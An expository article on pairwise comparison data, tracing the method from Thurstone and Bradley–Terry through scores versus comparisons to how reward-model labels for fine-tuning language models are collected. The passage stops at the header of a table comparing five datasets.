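# Pairwise comparison data for learning utilities and fine-tuning language models

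## What a pairwise comparison is taken to measure

Pairwise comparison is a measurement method in which a person looks at two items at a time and reports which has more of some quality, such as which weight is heavier or which essay is better. A statistical model then turns many of these reports into a number for each item. Psychologists worked out the method in the 1920s, and the World Chess Federation rates its players with a version of it. Since 2019 AI developers have also used it to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of what people want from an answer, such as clarity, tact and the right length, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers.

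A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text called the prompt, written x, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The resulting answer is the response, written y. If a response has three tokens, drawn with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole response had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, so most other runs would have produced something else. A model therefore has a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model being trained is called a policy. Running it twice on the same prompt usually produces two different responses to compare.

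A model trained only on web text continues the text it is given, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has not been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller body of chosen data). Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling act and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been fine-tuned, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. Pairwise comparisons are one kind of data used for fine-tuning.

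From here on, a comparison means one judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. The person who makes it is the labeler; a model that does the same job is an AI labeler. The record contains the prompt, the response the labeler preferred, and the other response, but usually not the labeler's reasons. Some projects record more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people mark a tie, which they stored as half a vote for each response, or declare a pair impossible to compare, in which case they dropped it. Other projects ask how much better the preferred response is. But as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces the judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the size of the preference.

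### The assumption behind the label

To get numbers out of such thin records, one has to assume something about how the label came about. The usual assumption is that every response has a utility, a number u(x, y), with higher meaning better, and that the labeler acts as if computing

u(first response) − u(second response) + noise

and then reporting only the sign. If the total is positive, the label goes to the first response; if it is negative, to the second. The difference between the two utilities is the utility gap. The noise is a random number, drawn afresh for each comparison and as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size depends on the noise scale, s. A larger s means more labels that contradict the utilities.

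The running example is a prompt asking why the sky is blue, with four answers. A is correct and clear, B is correct but wordy, C is vague, and D is wrong. Their utilities are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −1.5, and the noise scale is 1. The utility gaps are 0.5 (A and B, B and C), 1.0 (A and C), 1.5 (C and D), 2.0 (B and D) and 2.5 (A and D). When a labeler compares A with B, the label depends on the gap of 0.5 plus noise. If the noise is −0.3, the total is 0.2 and the labeler picks A. If the noise is −0.8, the total is −0.3 and the labeler picks B, although A is better by assumption. D beats A only if the noise falls below −2.5, which is much rarer.

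Noise in the labels makes it possible to estimate how far apart the utilities are. If labelers never erred, they would prefer A to B every time and A to D every time, and the data would be the same if the utilities were 100, 3, 2 and 1. Error-free comparisons therefore give only the order of the utilities. With noise, labels contradict each other more often when the utilities are closer. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, labelers prefer A to B about 62 times in 100 and A to D about 92 times in 100.

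The utility is latent. An analyst infers it from labels, which do not fully determine it. Adding 10 to all four utilities changes none of the gaps between them, so the labels stay the same. They also stay the same if the utilities and the noise scale s are both doubled. The zero point and the unit are therefore conventions, and setting s to 1 is one way to fix the unit. In language model data, each comparison stays within one prompt, so one could add 10 to the utilities of every answer about the sky but not to those about tax law, and the data would fit equally well. An analyst therefore cannot tell from these comparisons whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging an estimated utility by how well it predicts new comparisons and by what happens when someone uses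 it, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute quantity.

The method doesn't require the labeler to have such a number in her head. The psychologist Louis Thurstone first set out the assumption in roughly this form in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He invited readers to call the process behind a judgement psychical, neural, chemical or electrical as they pleased, and said that if the scale had any physical reality, "we certainly have not the remotest idea what it may be like". The 2026 treatise takes the same position on human values, which may well not be single numbers. The assumption is that labelers choose as though there were one number behind each response, and their labels can be used to test this and show it to be false.

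### Where the noise comes from

The single word "noise" covers at least three different things, and they leave different traces in the data.

One is inattention. A labeler skims, misreads or clicks the wrong button, and the label then has nothing to do with either response. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one response is much better than the other. In the running example, this assumption lowers A's share against B, a close pair, from 62% to 61%, and A's share against D from 92% to 88%. No share can exceed 95%, however wide the gap. An analyst who ignored these mistakes would underestimate wide gaps, reading the 88% as a gap of about 2.0 when the true gap is 2.5.

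In a close call, by contrast, the labeler reads carefully, but A and B are almost equally good, so small accidents (which answer she read last, which sentence caught her eye) can decide her choice. Such contradictions are common when the gap in quality is small and disappear as it grows. The basic assumption describes this part of the noise best.

The last source is that a person judges differently on another day. Thurstone built his theory on the observation that the same observer, given the same pair again, does not always give the same answer. He also noticed that some of the variation cancels. A reader in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting samples, but the label doesn't change because only the difference between them counts. A change in what the reader values does not cancel. Suppose that on Tuesday the labeler is in the mood for detail, and the wordy answer B gains 0.8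 in her estimation while A gains nothing. B is now ahead by 0.3, and she will prefer it about 57 times in 100 while the mood lasts. Asking her the same question ten more times that afternoon would tend to confirm the wrong order. Repeats within a sitting can expose slips and close calls, but exposing a shift like this one requires a repeat on a later day, preferably after she has forgotten her first answer. The shift also breaks the assumption that the noise is drawn independently each time, because all of Tuesday's labels lean the same way.

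All of these differ from the case where two labelers want different things. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. Lasting differences of that kind are called heterogeneity, and treating them as noise around one shared utility is a separate and stronger assumption.

### From lifted weights to learned rewards

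The idea of measuring a mental quantity through the errors people make in telling things apart comes from psychophysics, the nineteenth-century study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Ernst Weber's law holds that the smallest increase a person reliably notices is a constant fraction of the starting amount. If 1 kg has to grow to 1.2 kg before people feel a difference, 30 kg has to grow to 36 kg. Gustav Fechner used this just noticeable difference as a unit of sensation, so he counted the steps from 1 to 1.2 kg and from 30 to 36 kg as equal increases in sensation.

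In *Psychophysical Analysis*, also from 1927, Thurstone thought it more illuminating to trace each judgement to the two stimuli and the variability of the observer's reaction to each. The method then no longer required a physical magnitude. It could be applied to the excellence of children's drawings, which has no physical measure, by counting how often people prefer one drawing to another. In the simplest version of his law, reactions to all items vary equally and independently, and the distance between two items is 1.414 times the normal deviate of the observed share of judgements favouring one of them (the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that share on the bell curve). If 76 judgements in 100 favour one drawing, the deviate is about 0.71 and the two drawings lie 1.0 apart, where the unit is the standard deviation of a single reaction. Statisticians now use the term "Thurstone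 model" for this case, in which normally distributed noise is added to a utility gap.

At almost the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a very similar model for rating chess players. *Introductory note to 1928*, by the statistician Glickman, explains that Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where not everyone had met everyone else equally often. He gave each player a positive strength and set the chance of winning equal to the player's own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. He tested the model on the New York tournament of 1924. His paper, which some date to 1928 and others to 1929, then went unnoticed for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the same formula in 1952, and it now bears their names. *Was the Rasch model Almost the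 Zermelo model?* records that they also advised working with the logarithms of the strengths, because these lie on a linear scale where differences are meaningful. Those logarithms are the utilities of the running example, and the Bradley–Terry model is Thurstone's model with logistic noise instead of normal noise. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, use the same formula.

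Zermelo asserted his formula without giving a reason for it. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce gave one, his choice axiom, which says roughly that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Suppose that a person choosing the best of all four answers in the running example picks A 48.6% of the time and B 29.5%. By the axiom, if she is offered only A and B, she must pick A in 48.6 ÷ (48.6 + 29.5), or 62%, of cases. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that anyone whose choices obey the axiom behaves as if each option had a fixed strength, and that for two options this gives the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Luce restricted the argument to simple decisions. He expected that in complex choices, where people first sort options into groups, the grouping would affect the result.

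Economists derived utility differently. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions (she can rank any two options, her rankings never form a cycle, and two more technical requirements), then one utility function represents them. Their theorem includes no noise, and the spacing of its utilities comes from choices between gambles, whereas in Thurstone's tradition it comes from how often people contradict themselves. Random utility theory, which economists and psychologists developed around 1960, combined the two approaches by giving each option a fixed part and a random part and assuming that the person chooses the option with the larger sum. Lambert argues that training on comparisons relies on the 1947 theorem even though its conditions mostly fail, since preferences drift, depend on framing and sometimes form cycles. Random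 utility theory partly answers this objection by treating occasional reversals as noise. But if most labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and this pattern persists as the data grow, no set of utilities with symmetric noise will reproduce it.

Machine learning researchers began using human judgement as a training signal in the late 2000s. TAMER learned from scores that people gave to an agent's individual actions. Around 2012, several groups turned to comparisons between stretches of behaviour, on small problems and in one case with simulated judges. Christiano and colleagues scaled this up in 2017 to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, which the paper describes as a latent factor explaining the judgements, and the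 agent was trained to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Language-model developers adopted this scheme with few changes. In the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, developers first fine-tune a model on example answers so that it responds to questions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second neural network that estimates the utility of any response to any prompt. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses earn higher estimates. They subtract a KL penalty, weighted by β, from these estimates. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of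 the reference model, a fixed earlier version of the policy. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and about 31,000 in the last stage. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often train on the result of the check and use comparisons for questions that have no answer key.

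## Deciding whether to ask for comparisons, scores or written answers

Labelers can write the answer they want the model to give, called a demonstration. They can also score an existing response, say from 1 to 5, or compare two responses. InstructGPT's developers used demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. The usual reasons for adding comparisons are claims about what people find easy and how they use numbers, and some of these claims are better supported than others.

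### Why fine-tuning came to rely on comparisons

Writing a good answer takes knowledge, effort and some skill with prose, while choosing between two answers mostly takes reading. This difference is smaller than it was for the simulated backflip, though. A labeler who knows why the sky is blue can write answer A in a few minutes, and the model can learn from every word of it, whereas a comparison records only which of two answers she preferred. Demonstrations are therefore worth the effort early on, when the model still tends to continue a question instead of answering it and many pairs would contain two useless responses.

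Judging is not always easy either. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked crowd workers which of two paragraphs contained more misspelled words. The workers were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. To compare the paragraphs, they still had to find the mistakes. Presumably the same is true of long programs. If one of two programs has a subtle bug, a labeler may have to solve the problem herself before she can tell which is right.

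A more ambitious claim is that labelers can rank answers that are better than any they could write. Suppose the best answer a labeler can write is about as good as B, which has a utility of 0.5. A model that imitates her learns to produce answers like B, but its responses vary, and occasionally one is as good as A. She prefers A to B 62 times in 100, so over many labels the training favours A, which she could not have written. This works only if the model sometimes produces A, because she can only choose among the responses she is shown. She must also be able to recognise that A is better. If B contains a mistake that she finds convincing, collecting more of her labels will reinforce the mistake.

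Some evidence fits this claim but doesn't settle it. In the Nvidia paper *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on people's scores and comparisons and used it to fine-tune Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model's result on the Arena Hard benchmark, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, although labelers wrote no example answers for this stage. However, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4-Turbo is generally considered weaker than some of the models in the comparison. The result shows that comparisons and scores can improve a model without new demonstrations, but not that its answers surpassed what the labelers could have written.

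The last argument concerns the scores themselves. One can write labeler k's score as

score = a(k) + b(k) × utility + noise

where a(k) is her generosity and b(k) is how much of the scale she uses. A strict labeler may give the excellent answer A a 3, while a generous one gives the vague answer C a 4. If each response goes to only one of them, C comes out ahead. When a single labeler compares the two responses, her generosity cancels, and b(k) cannot reverse the order as long as it is positive.

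Even experts differ in this way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, even though they had a written description of each level and could look at reference paintings throughout. Part of the spread may reflect real differences between the paintings, since panels of five judged different types. The argument against scores is also weaker if each labeler scores many responses and the developer assigns them at random, because an analyst can then estimate a(k) and b(k) and remove them. Labelers also differ in how they make comparisons. Some of the same experts never declared a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of cases.

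### One bit against a number

One objection to asking for comparisons is that scores seem to be always at least as good. A comparison yields at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, whereas a score between 0 and 100 can take 101 values. Anyone with two scores can also turn them into a comparison by checking which is higher, but can't recover the scores from the comparison alone.

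Shah, Parekh and colleagues showed the flaw in this objection in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and again in the 2015 paper. It assumes that people compare two items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting. If they compare in some other way that involves less noise, the comparison can be worth more than the two scores. Which is better then depends on how quickly the errors shrink as judgements accumulate.

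The running example gives a feel for this. Suppose labelers compare A with B 100 times. The expected share for A is 62%, give or take about 5 points, which translates into a utility gap of 0.5, give or take about 0.21. After 400 comparisons the uncertainty falls to about 0.10. Four times the labels halve the typical error, exactly as when one averages scores. More generally, if labelers make n judgements spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item is

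- for scores: (noise in a score)² × d ÷ n
- for comparisons: a constant × (noise in a comparison)² × d ÷ n

where "noise" is a standard deviation and the constant depends on how far apart the utilities are relative to the noise. Shah and colleagues proved this for the Thurstone model, on condition that n is large enough and labelers compare every pair equally often. Since d ÷ n appears in both lines, neither the size of the project nor the number of items affects which format wins. The choice turns on the noise per judgement.

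Their proofs do not determine the constant precisely enough to give a threshold, but we can calculate it for closely matched items. For these, a comparison contains about 64% as much information about the gap as a direct numerical estimate with the same noise, so reducing the number to one bit loses only about a third. The constant is then about 0.79, and comparisons are better if their noise is less than 1.13 times the noise in a single score. A labeler who compared items by scoring both and subtracting would have 1.41 times the noise, so the objection would be right for her. Comparing therefore has to be at least a fifth less noisy than subtracting two scores to be the better choice. It also works best on close pairs. When the gap is twice the noise, the 64% drops to 13% because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

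The advice in the 2014 paper is to run a small pilot in both formats on items whose right answers are known, and to measure the noise in each before choosing. Chatbot responses often have no right answer to check against, so a developer would have to settle for measuring how often repeated judgements agree.

### What crowd workers and experts did

The same researchers ran such a test on seven tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task they recruited 100 workers and assigned them at random to score items or to compare them in pairs. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting ties as half an error. For tag-lines and search results, which have no right answer, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. These are the 2015 figures, with the median time a worker needed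 for the whole task:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
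| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in six of the seven tasks, though several of the differences are small enough to be chance. The clear gains were for circles and piano notes, where people perceive a difference directly but have no good way to put a number on it. Comparing had no advantage for tag-lines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's prose. Workers who compared also finished sooner, but they saw the items two at a time and gave fewer answers, so the times in the table don't show that one comparison takes less time than one score.

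For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the underlying values from five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Comparisons had a higher tau on all three tasks, with 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.55 against 0.09 for distances. Comparisons also gave smaller errors in the estimated values for distances and piano notes, while the formats tied on spelling.

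The distance result deserves less weight than the others. Workers who order 80% of pairs correctly should have a tau of about 0.6 on those pairs, so a tau of 0.09 for five of them together is oddly low. The 2014 paper reports a 46% error from scoring distances and the 2015 paper reports 20%, yet the estimates based on the scores are identical in both.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, used six of these tasks to test whether direct comparisons and comparisons converted from scores follow the same distribution. They pooled 2,017 direct comparisons with 1,671 converted ones and repeatedly reshuffled them between the two groups. About 3 in 1,000 reshuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. The two formats therefore yield different data, which undermines the assumption behind the one-bit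 objection. But a difference in noise alone could produce this result, and different workers used each format, so the test does not show that any one person would choose one item and score the other higher.

The 2026 study of paintings is closer to ideal in this respect because the same experts both scored and compared the works. Five experts for each of three types of painting scored 50 works on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same qualities. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and correlated it with the whole panel's ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. When the researchers converted the scores into comparisons of the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7%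 of them, against 42.4% for direct comparisons. Comparisons helped most on overall quality and artistic conception and least on colour, which suggests that they are most useful where the criterion is vague, as it is when people judge which answer is more helpful.

Comparing took the experts much longer than scoring, at about 108 hours for 45,900 comparisons and 7 hours for 3,750 scores. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, while three experts' scores reached 0.910 in about a fifth of the time. These correlations are not quite comparable, since each format has its own panel ranking and three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Still, a developer with a fixed budget needs to know how well scoring would have done with the same hours, and the study did not test this. The experts had also already studied and scored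 the paintings they compared, so some of the extra agreement may come from familiarity.

### A matched test on language model data

The best evidence for language models comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Earlier projects had collected either scores or comparisons, so a difference between reward models could have come from different prompts or labelers. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same pairs of responses. Labelers first scored each response on five attributes, including helpfulness, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people labeled each pair. The researchers discarded pairs on which labelers disagreed too widely or had no clear preference on average, which left 7,118 comparisons.

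The researchers trained reward models in two ways, both starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One kind learned to predict the labelers' helpfulness score by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and that score. The other followed the Bradley–Terry model, learning to give the preferred response the higher number. The researchers then measured the pairwise accuracy of both kinds, averaged over four categories, on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

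- Predicting scores: 93.0%
- Bradley–Terry, using only which response won: 91.5%
- Bradley–Terry, with "better" counting double and "much better" triple: 92.7%
- Score prediction first, then weighted Bradley–Terry: 93.7%

On a test of this size, chance can move a result by about half a percentage point, so 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively tied. The tie counts slightly in favour of scores, because RewardBench tests only which response is better, which comparisons measure directly and scores do not. The plain version did worst, which suggests that the usual practice of reducing every judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" lowers accuracy. Combining the two formats gives a modest gain, and a further adjustment to the weights brought the best model to 94.1%, the top of the public leaderboard in October 2024.

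Label quality mattered far more than format, since careless labeling can lower accuracy by twenty points and the choice of format changes it by only one or two. On the harder chat questions in the same benchmark, a Llama-3-70B reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 scores exceeded 80%. Earlier researchers had trained Llama-3-70B reward models on three older public datasets, some with comparisons and some with scores, and none got past 60%.

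Wang and colleagues also asked labelers to explain each choice in writing. A model trained to write such an explanation before choosing scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. The explanations helped people understand the data more than they helped the model. They were free-form and covered fewer than 7,000 tasks, so a larger or more structured collection might do better.

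### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons have no zero point separating good answers from bad ones. Suppose a fifth answer about the sky, E, is even worse than D, with a utility of −2.5. Labelers will prefer D to E about 73% of the time, as often as they prefer A to C, because both gaps are 1.0. A reward model trained on those labels cannot learn that D is wrong and A is right. Nvidia therefore let its labelers tick "Neither response is valid", and the researchers dropped those judgements. This keeps pointless pairs out of the training data but also discards the information that both answers were bad.

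Scores retain information about a response's absolute quality. In the matched test, the score-predicting model's outputs stayed roughly within the 0-to-4 range of its training data, so a 4 meant a perfectly helpful response to any prompt. The best Bradley–Terry model's outputs ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and no number in that range has a fixed meaning. A developer who wants to reject every answer below a certain standard therefore needs a score-predicting model, although either model can be used to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt.

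For the paintings, too, comparisons settled the order but not the exact scores. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to convert the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The two methods produced almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.999, but their scores differed by 0.28 points on average. The difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers fixed the scale using a few paintings whose scores the experts had agreed on, at most six for each quality. This suggests a compromise in which labelers mostly compare responses but also score a few to fix the scale.

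A harder problem is that comparisons and scores can contradict each other. A labeler may choose A over B when she sees them together but give B the higher score when she sees each alone. Psychologists call this a preference reversal and have studied it since the 1970s with gambles, where people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. Something similar could easily happen with text. If B is wordy, it may seem thorough when the labeler reads it alone, and she may notice how much of it is padding only when she sees it beside A.

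It is not well settled how often scores and comparisons disagree in language model data. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores and rankings from the same labelers disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. In Nvidia's data the two formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But the labelers had just written down their scores when they made the comparison, so they may have avoided contradicting them. The data show more clearly that scores are coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, labelers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

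If reversals were only noise, they would go in both directions about equally often. If they lean one way, for instance because scores favour longer answers and comparisons favour shorter ones, then no single utility can explain both formats, and a developer has to choose which format's utility to learn. One argument for scores is that a person using a chatbot usually sees only one answer. An argument for comparisons is that a missing warning or a wrong date is much easier to notice when the other answer gets it right.

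### Where human comparisons fit now

Developers now use comparisons less where a program can check the answer. Testing code by running it costs less than paying a labeler and gives an absolute result, so it also shows when both answers are wrong. Human comparisons remain useful for the many questions with no answer key. Nvidia's 2025 paper is an example of how developers now collect them. It used about 7,000 pairs on general prompts, with several labelers per pair and heavy filtering, whereas OpenAI had used some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. A natural alternative to comparison is scoring with a written rubric, which describes what a good answer must contain and makes scores more consistent. But the painting experts had a rubric for every quality and still agreed more when they compared.

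AI labelers are the stronger alternative because they can make many comparisons cheaply. Zhao and colleagues used about 31,000 queries to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, to compare about 3,000 unlabeled paintings with a fixed pool of 50. They converted the results into scores and trained the same model on them, which raised its rank correlation with the experts' judgements from 0.504 to 0.709. They used the experts' comparisons only for testing.

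Human comparisons may be hardest to replace for evaluating reward models. Wang and colleagues found that their reward model trailed a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, by nearly six points on RewardBench's harder chat questions. They then separated the questions by whether people or GPT-4 had decided the right answer. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions decided by people, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points on those decided by GPT-4. The rival's training data apparently included judgements by GPT-4, so much of its lead may have come from agreeing with GPT-4 rather than with people. Nobody could have detected this without the human labels.

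## Collecting the comparisons

A project starts by collecting prompts, which should resemble the requests that the finished model will receive. OpenAI had few of these when it began work on InstructGPT, because customers rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, so it asked its labelers to write some. Customers later supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI removed near-duplicates, capped each customer at 200 prompts, and put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data. If a customer's prompts had appeared in both, the reward model could have done well on the test because it had been trained on similar requests from the same customer.

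### From prompts to labeled pairs

One or more models then generate the responses. If both come from the same model, the developer controls how much they differ by setting the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which gives more varied responses but also more bad ones. Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

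Two responses from one well-trained policy are often about equally good, which makes them hard to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) measured how often labelers chose the same summary as the researchers. The rate ranged from about 65% to 85%, and was lowest when the least proficient labelers compared two high-temperature samples from a single fine-tuned policy. Using different models usually widens the gap in quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, drew on 17 models and never paired a model with itself. However, a reward model trained on such pairs may learn to recognise the better model's style, such as an opening phrase it often uses, instead of what makes its answers better.

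A developer who wants to know whether one feature matters can edit a response and pair it with the original, or generate two responses with a single difference in the set-up. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used the second method, having the same model answer a person's query once with access to notes about that person and once without. An AI model then picked, from 100 candidate pairs per person, the 15 with the largest relevant differences. Selecting pairs this way makes each label more informative, but the results no longer show how often a user would notice any difference in ordinary use.

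Labelers then need instructions, and changing the instructions changes which utility the labels measure. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A clear answer to a dangerous request could therefore be preferred in training and rejected in evaluation. Anthropic mostly let people follow their own idea of what was helpful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Nvidia encouraged its labelers to search the internet but banned language models, because a labeler who asks a chatbot which answer is better reports the chatbot's preference.

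Examples also help labelers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave the labeling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how often they agreed with researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. It is unclear whether this improved consistency, since the screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic instead spot-checked how well its workers wrote, expecting that people who hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well. For HelpSteer3, labelers needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions and software engineering experience to judge code.

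Labeling software should place each response on the left or right at random. Suppose labelers favor the response on the left, which adds 0.2 to its apparent utility. Response A then beats response B 67% of the time from the left and 57% from the right. With random placement the average is 62%, the same as without the bias, so the bias does little harm. If A were always on the right, an analyst would see only the 57% and underestimate A's utility.

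Labelers should see some pairs again later with the sides reversed, and a few pairs should contain the same response twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both checks in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This suggests that similarity ratings are fairly consistent, but a one-point shift is enough to reverse a slight preference. When labelers must choose between identical responses, a left-hand bonus of 0.2 means they choose the left one 55% of the time. It takes around 400 such choices to reliably tell 55% from 50%, so this check requires pooling choices across the team rather than testing each labeler separately.

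Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, a labeler who would match her earlier answers 70% of the time in the long run could easily match anywhere from 50% to 90% of them, so the test identifies only the least reliable people.

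Finally, the developer should store who made each comparison and when, which side each response was on, and which model and settings produced each response. Without the labeler's identity, no one can later tell whether inconsistent labels came from a careless labeler or a difficult pair, or test a reward model on people whose labels were not in its training data.

### What the labeler may answer

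The simplest format is a forced choice between the two responses. Every judgement then produces a label, even when the labeler sees no difference and has to guess. Random guesses would only add noise, but in practice people may break ties by picking the left-hand response or the longer one, and a reward model can learn that bias.

Offering a tie avoids this but produces fewer decisive labels. In the memory study, 148 of the 821 usable judgements, or 18%, were ties. A tie option also adds a difference between people, since one labeler calls a tie what another calls a slight preference. Developers usually drop ties before training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic went further: they had workers who could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference, and treated the rest alike.

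Discarding weak preferences distorts the estimated utility gaps. Suppose the labeler in the running example reports the weakest preference whenever the utility gap plus noise falls between −1 and 1. She does this for 44% of her comparisons of A with B. Among the rest, A wins 67% of the time instead of 62%, so an analyst who doesn't allow for the missing labels estimates the gap as 0.73 instead of 0.5. The estimated gap between A and D becomes 3.3 instead of 2.5. The estimated order is still correct, but the distorted gaps are a reason to keep weak answers and use a model that allows for them.

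A graded answer also records how much better the labeler thinks one response is. HelpSteer3 used six steps, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no middle option. Nvidia's earlier results showed that using the strength of preferences can make a reward model more accurate. But strengths are hard to compare between teams of labelers. Scale AI's labelers, who judged general, science and coding questions, most often gave answers near "better". Labelers at Translated, the company that handled the multilingual questions, gave weaker preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their labelers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences in quality. If the training differed, "slightly better" from one team may mean the same as "better" from the other.

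Labelers read less when they rank several responses together than when they judge each pair separately. OpenAI showed each labeler between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked her to score each from 1 to 7, then rank them all, with ties where two seemed equally good. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The labeler would have to read 72 responses instead of nine if she judged those 36 pairs separately.

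Those 36 labels provide less information than 36 independent comparisons. If a labeler misses the mistake in D and ranks it first, the pairs A–D, B–D and C–D are all wrong. A ranking also can't show cyclic preferences, which are one of the signs that no single utility fits her judgements. Correlated labels also cause problems in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. This also saved computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

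### Five collections compared

InstructGPT's data and Anthropic's, both from 2022, set the pattern for later projects. The others below show how far the designs have since diverged.

| Dataset | How people judged | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
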